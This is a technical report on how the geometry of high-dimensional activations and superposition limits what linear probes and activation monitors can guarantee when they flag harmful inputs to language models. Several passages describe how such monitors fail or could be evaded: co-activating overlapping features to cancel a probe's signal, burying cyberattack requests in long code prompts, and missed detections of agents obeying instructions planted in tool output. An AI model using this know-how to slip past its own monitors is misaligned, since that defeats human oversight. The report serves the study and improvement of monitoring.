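# How the geometry of high-dimensional representations limits what probes and monitors can guarantee

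## Probes, monitors and what a guarantee would say

Activation monitoring means reading a neural network's internal numbers while the network runs, to detect something about its input or what it will do. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Every layer rewrites that list. The list that one layer holds for one token is an activation vector, and its length, d, is part of the model's design. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists d = 4,096 for the openly available language models LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

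An activation vector is a point in a space of d dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is about dogs" or "asks for help with a cyberattack", whose value the network may store in that vector. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features have to share dimensions. Monitoring adds little computation, because the model computes its activation vectors anyway and the detector that reads them is small. Google DeepMind already runs such detectors in its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

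### The linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation vector x by its inner product with one fixed vector w, plus a constant b:

s(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels (say 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones), runs the network on them, saves the activation vectors from one layer and searches for the w and b that best fit the labels. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and assigns a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Training then adjusts w and b in small steps to lower the average penalty. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the slope of the average penalty with respect to w as the average of (σ(s(x)) − y)·x over the training examples, where y is the label.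 Each example's contribution to the slope is therefore proportional to the probe's current error on that example.

In a three-dimensional example, one harmful request has activation vector (2, 1, 0) and one harmless request has (0, 1, 2). Training starts from w = (0, 0, 0) and b = 0, so both requests get a probability of 0.5. The slope is ½[−0.5·(2, 1, 0) + 0.5·(0, 1, 2)] = (−0.5, 0, 0.5). One step of size 1 against the slope gives w = (0.5, 0, −0.5) and leaves b at 0. The harmful request now scores 1 and the harmless one −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The middle coordinate gets no weight because it has the same value in both requests.

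Suppose a new request has activation vector (1, 3, 0.4). Its score is 0.5·1 − 0.5·0.4 = 0.3. The operator separately chooses a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alarm. A monitor is a detector together with its threshold. A real text has many tokens, each with its own activation vector, and the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages the token scores.

A probe needs someone to name the feature and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat probes as tests for a property named in advance and SAEs as a way to find candidate features in unlabelled data.

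### Detectors that measure distance

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal operation, so its designers don't have to foresee the danger. The simplest kind computes how far a new activation vector lies from the average of the normal ones and flags anything beyond a cut-off. The approach works only if dangerous inputs produce unusual activation vectors and harmless inputs mostly do not.

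A distance-based filter stores known bad examples, or failure states of a controlled system such as a robot, and blocks anything within a set radius of one. This works only if new bad cases fall near the stored ones and harmless cases do not.

The three detectors can give different results for the same input. Suppose an anomaly detector is built on the harmless example and a filter on the harmful one, both with a cut-off distance of 2. The request at (1, 3, 0.4) is 2.75 from the harmless vector, so the anomaly detector flags it, but it is 2.27 from the harmful vector, so the filter lets it pass. The linear probe, with its threshold at 0, flags it. The middle coordinate, which the probe does not use, contributes more than half of the squared distance in both cases. A probe can learn to leave out a direction unrelated to harm, whereas plain distance counts every direction equally, and a real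 activation vector has thousands of them.

### Error rates

A monitor's operating point at a given threshold consists of its true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One alternative to logistic regression that takes less compute uses the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation vectors as the probe's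 direction. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), that difference reached an AUROC of 0.741 at a single layer, and a learned direction reached 0.806.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If it scores six of 100 harmless cases above every harmful case and the other 94 below every harmful case, its AUROC is 0.94. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5 percent of harmless cases must set the threshold high enough to exclude at least one of those six. That threshold is above every harmful case, so the monitor catches none of them.

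### Random directions in thousands of dimensions

A probe's score depends on the angle between w and x, and angles behave differently in high-dimensional space than in the plane. Let u and v be two vectors of length 1 whose directions are independent and uniformly random. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that u = (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ equal to v₁, the first coordinate of v. Because v has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates sum to 1, and because no coordinate is special, each square averages 1/d. The typical size of v₁ is therefore 1/√d, and by symmetry its mean is 0.

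In three dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between two random directions is 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. At d = 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the angle is about 89 degrees, so two random directions are almost perpendicular.

Larger overlaps are so rare that the space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. The calculation is easiest for vectors whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d with random signs, because their inner product is a sum of d independent terms, each +1/d or −1/d. The chance that this sum has size t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Bandeira and colleagues prove in full. For d = 4,096 and t = 0.15, that is about 2 in 10²⁰. A billion such vectors make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so the chance that even one pair reaches an overlap of 0.15 is below 1 percent. By comparison,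 at most 4,096 directions in this space can be exactly perpendicular to one another. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives the same pattern for random points in a ball, where the number of pairwise almost orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Four things that "guarantee" can mean

People can mean different things when they call a monitor reliable. The strongest claim is a uniform guarantee, a bound that holds for every allowed input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines one for linear probes: the probe's score must stay within ε of the feature's true value for all inputs in a stated set. Proving such a guarantee requires a model of how the network stores features. In the paper's model, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. At most k features are active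 at once, and their values lie between −1 and 1. If a probe responds to its own feature with strength 1 and to every other feature with strength below ε/k, the other features together change the score by less than ε, whichever of them are active. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, those unwanted responses must stay below 0.01. Random directions do not meet this condition even in d = 4,096 dimensions, where their typical overlap is 0.016.

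A uniform guarantee for a distance-based filter would be even harder to get. It would require proving that every harmful input lands inside the blocked radius, which would require a description of all harmful inputs, not only the stored ones.

A high-probability guarantee is weaker because it may fail with a small stated probability under a stated random model. Random overlaps have random signs and partly cancel. Ten active features of value 1, with directions that are random relative to the probe, shift its score by about √10 × 0.016, or 0.05, and the shift stays within 0.1 about 96 percent of the time. The same network that fails the uniform condition therefore does reasonably well by this standard. The guarantee depends entirely on the random model, though. An attacker who knew the directions could search a million features for the ten that overlap most with the probe. Their overlaps would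 average about 0.07, and activating all ten would shift the score by about 0.7, most of the way from "absent" to "present". It may not be possible to write a text that activates exactly those ten, but the probability calculation does not rule it out.

A calibration guarantee bounds an error rate on future data that resemble data already in hand. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives one for activation monitors. Suppose an operator collects n harmless cases, sets the threshold at the highest score among them, and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-positive rate can exceed 5 percent only if all n cases came from the lower-scoring 95 percent of harmless cases, and the chance of that is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5 percent at n = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 harmless cases to be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is no higher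 than 5 percent.

That argument does not depend on w, d or the geometry of the activation vectors. It works for any score, even random numbers, because it limits false alarms and guarantees nothing about the true-positive rate. It does require that the calibration cases are independent of one another and that future harmless cases come from the same distribution. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tests how much these assumptions matter, using classifiers from other fields. On random splits of real data, where calibration and test cases are interchangeable, rules with a proven bound broke their error budget at most 2 percent of the time. In a simulation where the test cases came from different groups, which violated the bound's assumptions, one such rule broke a 10 percent error budget far more often than the 10 percent of runs that its bound allows. The 95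 percent confidence interval for its failure rate was 19 to 37 percent.

A good benchmark score does not guarantee that a monitor will work in use. The score measures performance on one collection of cases, and treating it as a forecast assumes that future inputs will resemble those cases and that the chosen threshold will still suit them. Both assumptions have failed in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to its successors, but on an independent set of prompts they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Gao monitored a language-model agent for obedience to instructions planted in its tools' output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent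 of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe.

A probe's miss rate can change sharply with the input. Kramár and colleagues' plain averaging probe missed 14 percent of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99 percent when the researchers placed such requests inside very long prompts full of program code, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over so many harmless ones. Its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was 0.5 percent, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks.

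The uniform and high-probability guarantees depend on how directions overlap. The calibration guarantee doesn't, but only because it leaves open whether the monitor catches anything. The vectors in trained networks are also not randomly distributed. Luisto scaled the input token vectors of GPT-2, a small language model with d = 768, to length 1 and found that their average inner product was 0.27. Inner products between random directions would average 0, with a typical size of 0.036. The remaining question is which of these guarantees hold for the way activation vectors are actually distributed.

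## Superposition: more features than dimensions

The uniform guarantee above assumed a linear representation, in which the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. With m features, directions a_j and values f_j, that sum is:

x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_m a_m

When m is greater than d, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so at least two of them overlap and a probe for one feature may respond to another. Overlap alone is a weak criterion for superposition, because anyone can assign a million directions to a layer without checking that the layer preserves the corresponding values. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a set of features as being in superposition only if each feature's direction has a non-zero inner product with another direction in the set, and a single decoder can recover every feature's value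 with R² of at least 1 − ε. The decoder can be any function, including a non-linear one. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance, so perfect recovery gives 1 and always guessing the average gives 0.

Two overlapping directions in a thousand dimensions can meet this definition, so Shi and colleagues also measure the ratio of recoverable features to dimensions. A ratio above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions.

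### Neurons that respond to several features

A neuron here is one coordinate of the activation vector. Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition can produce such neurons, but so can rotating the feature directions. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so a probe along either one recovers its feature exactly. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't hinder a linear probe unless the feature directions themselves overlap.

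A neuron can also represent several features in a network with at least as many dimensions as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and training can preserve that arrangement.

### The toy models

The idea has earlier roots. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, then demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a list f of m feature values into d numbers and tries to rebuild the list:

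x = Af, f̂ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b)

The columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, so Aᵀx contains the inner product of x with each of them. The vector b holds one constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error and weighted more important features more heavily.

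Without the ReLU, the network kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. What it stored with the ReLU depended on sparsity. A network with five features and two dimensions stored only two features if all five were always active. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

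Suppose two independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, are stored as an opposite pair in a single number, x = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(x) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−x) recovers f₂, except when both features are active, because x is then 0 and both appear absent. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if we store only one feature and treat the other as always 0. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing the dimension makes the error ten times smaller. Shi and colleagues calculate that the ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05, whereas the best linear decoder's R² never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are.

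A monitor does better than you would expect from that 0.5, because applying a threshold is a non-linear step. An alarm at x > 0.5 catches 95 percent of the cases in which the first feature is active and never goes off when it is absent. It misses only the inputs in which the second feature is also active, so an attacker who could add the second feature to every harmful input would never trigger the alarm.

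Larger toy models formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, often in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives: one half in an opposite pair, two thirds in a triangle and two fifths in a pentagon. They suspected that these shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) supports that suspicion. It found that narrow networks barely represented some features, even though all the features had the same statistics, while wide networks represented every feature.

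The simplest toy models assume that features are independent, but in real text they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. In a 1,000-dimensional network, the months lay in a circle, and "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", since the two words often occur together.

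Overlap of this kind helps the network but could cause trouble for a monitor, because interference from related topics does not cancel like random noise. A probe along the direction for "cyberattack" might respond to any discussion of computer security, which could help explain why the transferred probes described earlier flagged so many harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Prieto and colleagues point out that the interference also matches the signal less well on new data if features occur together in different proportions than in training.

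### What a probe's score contains

Real activation vectors are unlikely to be exact sums of known features. Let ξ be the part that the sum leaves out, so that x = f₁a₁ + … + f_m a_m + ξ. A probe with vector w for feature i then has the score

s(x) = ⟨w, a_i⟩f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w, a_j⟩f_j + ⟨w, ξ⟩ + b

The term ⟨w, a_i⟩f_i is the signal: the feature's value multiplied by the probe's sensitivity to it.

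The sum over the other features is the cross-talk, or interference. An inactive feature adds nothing, which is why sparsity helps. An active one adds its value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and w. For features with positive values, positive overlaps raise the score and can cause false alarms, while negative overlaps lower it and can hide a harmful input.

The residual term, ⟨w, ξ⟩, covers noise, features missing from the list and anything the network doesn't store along a straight line, such as a quantity that varies along a curve. At d = 4,096, a residual of length 2 in a random direction typically changes the score of a length-1 probe by about 2/64, or 0.03. A residual of the same length along the probe's direction changes the score by 2. Limits on the overlap between features don't constrain this term, so a guarantee for a real network also needs a bound on ξ. Garg and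 colleagues' uniform guarantee assumes that ξ is zero.

### How small the overlaps can be

Training can choose the directions, but it cannot make all the overlaps arbitrarily small. Suppose the columns of A are m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with m > d. Their inner products form the m × m matrix G = AᵀA. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the diagonal sums to m, and so do the eigenvalues. At most d of them are non-zero, because A has only d rows. The sum of their squares is smallest when d eigenvalues all equal m/d, which gives d·(m/d)² = m²/d.

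The squared eigenvalues of G have the same sum as its squared entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves the total squared overlap:

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨a_i, a_j⟩² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

This sum counts each pair twice, so it has m(m − 1) terms. The largest squared overlap is at least the average one, which gives the Welch bound on the worst pair:

max |⟨a_i, a_j⟩| ≥ √[(m − d)/(d(m − 1))]

For five directions in a plane, the squared overlaps (cosine similarities) must sum to at least 7.5, counting each pair twice, and a regular pentagon reaches that minimum. The largest overlap, ignoring sign, must be at least 0.61, but in the pentagon it is 0.81. An arrangement can therefore meet the lower bound on the total without meeting the lower bound on the largest overlap.

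For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. The root-mean-square overlap cannot be smaller than this either. Training can therefore barely reduce the average squared overlap below its random level, although it can make the overlaps more even or affect which features overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that the overlaps can all equal the bound only if there are at most d(d + 1)/2 features, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096.

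The Welch bound also restricts the uniform guarantee. For ten active features and an error tolerance of 0.1, the sufficient condition given earlier requires every unwanted response to stay below 0.01. With 7,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound exceeds 0.01, so no arrangement of the features can meet the condition if each probe points along its own feature's direction. This rules out one way of proving accuracy, but other probe vectors or a different proof might still work.

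### Choosing a different probe vector

A readout is tied if each probe vector equals its feature's direction, and untied if the two can differ. Garg and colleagues illustrate the advantage of an untied readout with one feature for "cat" and another for "happy". If their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a tied probe for "cat" also responds to "happy" with strength 0.6. An untied probe can use the vector (1, −0.75), which responds to "cat" with strength 1 and to "happy" with strength 0. But this vector has length 1.25, so a residual along its direction affects the score 25 percent more than it would if the probe had length 1.

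This solution fails if the plane contains a third feature with its own direction. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both "happy" and the third direction, and a probe that uses the zero vector gives the same output for every input.

The same obstacle exists in any number of dimensions. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the m probe vectors. Reading every feature perfectly would require VᵀA to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but VᵀA has rank at most d. For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance σ², and no residual, Shi and colleagues show that the total expected squared error is at least σ²(m − d) for any linear readout. For a tied readout of length-1 directions, it is at least σ²m(m − d)/d. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the minimum error per feature is 0.9σ² for an untied readout and 9σ² for a tied one. The tied readout's error is therefore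 at least nine times that of always guessing the average, which is σ².

The tenfold improvement may not help a monitor detect the feature. If the feature directions are spread as evenly as the total-overlap bound allows, the best untied probe is the feature's own direction multiplied by d/m. Shortening the vector reduces the squared error by pulling every score towards the average, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so a monitor with its threshold rescaled to match flags the same inputs as before. An untied probe improves detection only when it points in a different direction from the feature, as in the cat and happy example.

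A monitor can still be useful when its probe has a large average error. In the earlier example, ten active features with random directions typically shifted a score by 0.05, for a mean squared error of about 0.0024. If each input activates ten of a million features at random, a given feature is active in one input out of 100,000, and its variance is only about 0.00001. A tied probe therefore estimates the feature's value much less accurately, by mean squared error, than always guessing its mean. But an active feature raises the score by 1, so a threshold at 0.5 would almost never misclassify inputs drawn from this random model.

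### Three features in a plane

Some failures have nothing to do with the choice of probe. Place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each pair has an inner product of −½, so the arrangement meets the Welch bound exactly. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the three tied scores are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU changes the negative scores to 0, so the decoder recovers all three values. If the first two features are both active with value t, the decoder returns t/2 for each.

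If all three features are active with value t, the activation vector is t(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) = (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same vector, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart, whether it is a linear probe, a large neural network or a distance-based filter. The error has no upper limit, since t can be any size. If the first feature were harmful, someone able to activate the other two at the same strength could erase every sign of it from this layer.

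Every layer with more features than dimensions (m > d) has collisions, where two different sets of non-negative feature values produce the same activation vector. Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives the two sets. A collision takes at most three features in a plane, but in 4,096 dimensions it may take as many as 4,097, in exact proportions that real text is unlikely to produce.

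Sparsity can rule out such collisions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, provides arrangements of directions that give every sufficiently sparse input a different activation vector. The triangle shows that well-separated directions are not enough to ensure this. Shi and colleagues stress that applying such a result to a trained network requires checking that its directions have the necessary property.

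### Evidence from trained language models

The overlap bounds are proven for any set of more than d unit vectors, but they don't show that a language model's layers store that many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Researchers using sparse autoencoders and similar methods have extracted millions of directions from language models, far more than any layer has dimensions. But the researchers choose the dictionary size, and a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several entries. The review adds that these methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. Measuring superposition directly from the weights would require knowing how features correspond to neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that nobody knows this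 for a real network, so its own measure relies on sparse autoencoders.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by treating each token as a feature. They began with toy models that had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (d). When the networks represented all the features with overlapping directions, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, because the squared overlaps also shrink like 1/d. The result held for three distributions of feature frequency, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. If feature frequencies fell steeply enough, the error followed a different power of d.

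They then examined four families of openly available language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Each model's final matrix has one row for each token it can predict. These models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most 8,192 dimensions, and every row had a non-zero length, so the output tokens have more directions than dimensions and many of those directions must overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d as models became wider. The part of the prediction error that depended on width fell with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the exponent of 1 in the toy models.

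That agreement fits the superposition account but doesn't rule out other explanations. Wider models are usually deeper, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the error due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite a theory based on averaging noise over many parameters, which predicts the same 1/d trend, although they argue that it applies mainly to models with more parameters than necessary. Random directions would also produce squared overlaps of 1/d, so the trend doesn't show that training arranged the directions carefully.

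The overlap measurements were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a line to them. The mean squared overlap in a particular model can also be far from 1/d. Luisto reports an average inner product of 0.27 for GPT-2's token vectors, which implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.073, or 56 times the value of 1/768 for random directions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so its final matrix has this large overlap too.

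The study measured only the final matrix, which is its biggest limitation for monitoring. Probes often read intermediate layers, where the relevant features are concepts such as deception or harmful intent, and nobody has a complete list of them. A decoder that recovers more than d separately defined features from one such layer to a stated accuracy would be direct evidence of superposition there.

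## Being represented linearly and being readable linearly

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models store features as directions in their activation vectors. Garg and colleagues separate two claims within it. The first, linear representation, is that the activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions, as this report has assumed so far. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature i has a fixed probe vector w_i whose inner product with x stays within ε of the feature's value f_i.

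Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activation vectors, so it relies on the feature being represented linearly. A linear probe relies on the feature being readable linearly from those vectors. People often treat these two properties as one, but a direction that works for steering may make a poor probe.

Adding a third feature to the earlier cat and happy example shows the difference. "Cat" has direction (1, 0), "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), and "question" has (0, 1). Only one feature is active at a time. The best fixed probe for "happy" is (0.42, 0.42), which gives 0.58 when "happy" is 1 and 0.42 when either of the others is 1. The error is 0.42 in each case, and any other probe would have a larger error in at least one of them. "Happy" is therefore linearly accessible at a tolerance of 0.45 but not at 0.4.

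A method that solves an optimization problem for each input can do better. Basis pursuit, a standard method from compressed sensing, finds the feature values that reproduce x exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. For x = (0.6, 0.8), "happy = 1" has a sum of 1, whereas "cat = 0.6, question = 0.8" has a sum of 1.4, so basis pursuit recovers the correct values exactly. But it relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. If "cat" and "question" are both 1, it wrongly returns 1.25 for "happy" and 0.25 for "cat".

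### The theorem

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to give all m features the uniform guarantee defined earlier, when at most k are active at once and the designer may choose both the feature directions and the probe vectors. They proved that a width of order k² log m is enough for any fixed ε, and that a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. Basis pursuit needs a width of only order k log(m/k).

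Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need, but only about doubles the width that basis pursuit needs. The total number of features, m, matters much less. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log m, so a layer can have exponentially many readable features as long as few are active at once.

The figure for basis pursuit holds only under certain conditions on the feature directions. Two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k features, so they are guaranteed to give different activation vectors only if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. Compressed sensing usually assumes the stronger restricted isometry property, which requires the matrix A to nearly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero values. Random matrices of the stated width have this property with high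 probability, but a trained network's directions may not.

Basis pursuit also requires the directions as input. In simulations by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a similar sparse solver recovered features almost perfectly when given the true directions. The same solver did not recover the features when given directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. The smaller width therefore applies to a decoder that knows the true directions, which nobody knows for a real language model.

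### Why k² log m dimensions are enough

The proof relies on the condition given earlier, that every unwanted response stays below ε/k. Each probe points along its own feature's direction, so the task is to find m directions whose pairwise overlaps are all below ε/k.

Random directions work if d is large enough. For the random-sign vectors described earlier, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a particular pair overlaps by ε/k or more to 2·exp(−dε²/2k²), and there are fewer than m²/2 pairs. The chance that any pair fails is therefore below δ if

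d ≥ (2k²/ε²)·(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The square appears because typical overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so halving the permitted overlap requires four times as many dimensions. Only the search for directions is random. Once a set of directions passes the test, its guarantee holds for every allowed input.

### Why not many fewer will do

The lower bound has to hold for probes that point in any direction, so the overlaps between feature directions alone aren't enough to prove it. Garg and colleagues instead use the matrix of responses M = VᵀA, which has one row per probe and rank at most d.

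The uniform guarantee requires each diagonal entry of this table to exceed 1 − ε, because a probe has to detect its own feature when nothing else is active. It also rules out any row with 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. If a row did have that many, some k of them would share a sign, and activating the k corresponding features together would shift the probe's score by more than ε.

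A 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon gives a lower bound on the rank of such tables. If an n × n table has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are below η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)), provided that η lies between 1/√n and ½. Applied to the whole of M, the theorem would show only that a layer with too few dimensions has at least one pair of strongly interfering features, and one pair is not enough for a contradiction.

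The proof applies Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, which is about 24,400 for a million features and k = 10. If d is too small, each group contains at least one interfering pair. These pairs can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between every interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of a given size contains one. Here it implies an average of at least 2k strong unwanted responses per probe, so at least one probe has that many, which contradicts the guarantee.

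A monitor's score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, which is a weaker requirement than recovering an accurate value. Garg and colleagues still obtained a lower bound of the same order for this case, with features that are 0 or 1 and a separate threshold for each probe. Passing the score through an increasing function such as a sigmoid doesn't help, because any cut-off that separates the outputs corresponds to one that separates the original scores. The bound does not cover decoders with two or more layers.

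### A feature's direction and its probe's direction

Garg and colleagues also showed that a feature's direction and its best probe can be almost perpendicular. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, take m nearly perpendicular vectors c_i of length 1. Add two directions of length 1, p and q, that are perpendicular to each other and to all the c_i. Then set

a_i = c_i + 3p, w_i = c_i + 3q

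The response ⟨w_i, a_j⟩ equals ⟨c_i, c_j⟩, so the probes work exactly as well as they would without p and q. Yet each feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with its own probe and about 0.9 with any other feature's direction.

Large overlaps between feature directions are therefore weak evidence that probes must fail. For example, the average inner product of 0.27 between GPT-2's token vectors could come mostly from a shared component like 3p, which does not affect a well-chosen probe. It would affect a probe built from the difference between the average activation vectors for harmful and harmless inputs, because that difference points along a_i if the other features are equally common in both. In this construction, such a probe responds to its own feature with strength 10 and to every other feature with strength about 9.

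These arrangements require long vectors. If no feature vector or probe vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². For vectors of length at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the cosine must be at least 0.9. In the example above, both vectors have length 3.2, and the probe's length also makes it more sensitive to the residual.

Sparse autoencoders learn two vectors for each feature: an encoder vector that reads the feature and a decoder vector that helps rebuild the activation vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 between the two in the language model Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values for Llama-3.1-8B were substantially lower throughout. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more serious mismatch, in which a decoder vector has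 the correct direction but its encoder almost never activates because other entries take up the few active places. A test that compares only decoder directions would count that feature as recovered.

### A weaker guarantee for random directions

The uniform guarantee has to survive the worst combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes the set of active features first and then draws all m directions independently and uniformly at random. Each probe points along its own feature. Because random overlaps partly cancel, the typical interference in one probe's score is no more than √(k/d). The chance that it reaches ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k). Adding up this chance over all m probes shows that every feature's value is accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

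d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

This width grows with k log m, without the square. The formula makes no allowance for noise, and reserving half the tolerance for it would quadruple the width. Vompa's treatment also assumes that the noise is independent of the features and their directions.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth in width like k log m is also necessary in a closely related random model. It studies probes that detect pairs of features, such as a monitor would need if it should react only when a dangerous substance and a request for instructions are both present. Adding the two features' directions gives a probe that scores about 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of them are present. As k, m and m/k grow, the probability that these probes classify all pairs correctly approaches 1 above a critical width and 0 below it.

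The critical width depends on the threshold. For a million features with ten active, Li and colleagues' leading-order formulas give about 2,190 dimensions with the threshold midway between 1 and 2, and about 1,370 with the best threshold. The best threshold is above the midpoint because pairs that should not trigger an alarm vastly outnumber those that should.

### Widths for a million features

The table uses explicit bounds to compare the two guarantees for single features, with m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

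| Guarantee | Sufficient d for k = 10 | Sufficient d for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All features on one input, random directions (Vompa) | 1,530 | 15,300 |
| All features on every input, limiting each overlap (Garg and colleagues) | 25,800 | 2,580,000 |
| All features on every input, counting combinations | 11,900 | 885,000 |

The last row extends Vompa's calculation to every set of k active features and every choice of signs. There are about 10⁵³ sets of ten features, and their logarithm adds a term proportional to k inside the brackets, so the result again includes a k² term. The row's smaller result shows that 25,800 dimensions are sufficient but not necessary. For k = 100, limiting each overlap separately is useless because a layer with a million dimensions could give every feature its own dimension.

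A layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for the random-model guarantee at k = 10 but not at k = 100. But for a single probe at k = 100, the chance that interference shifts its score by 0.5 or more is at most 2·exp(−5.12), or about 1.2 percent. The true chance in this model is about 0.14 percent, because the interference is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.156, so a shift of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations.

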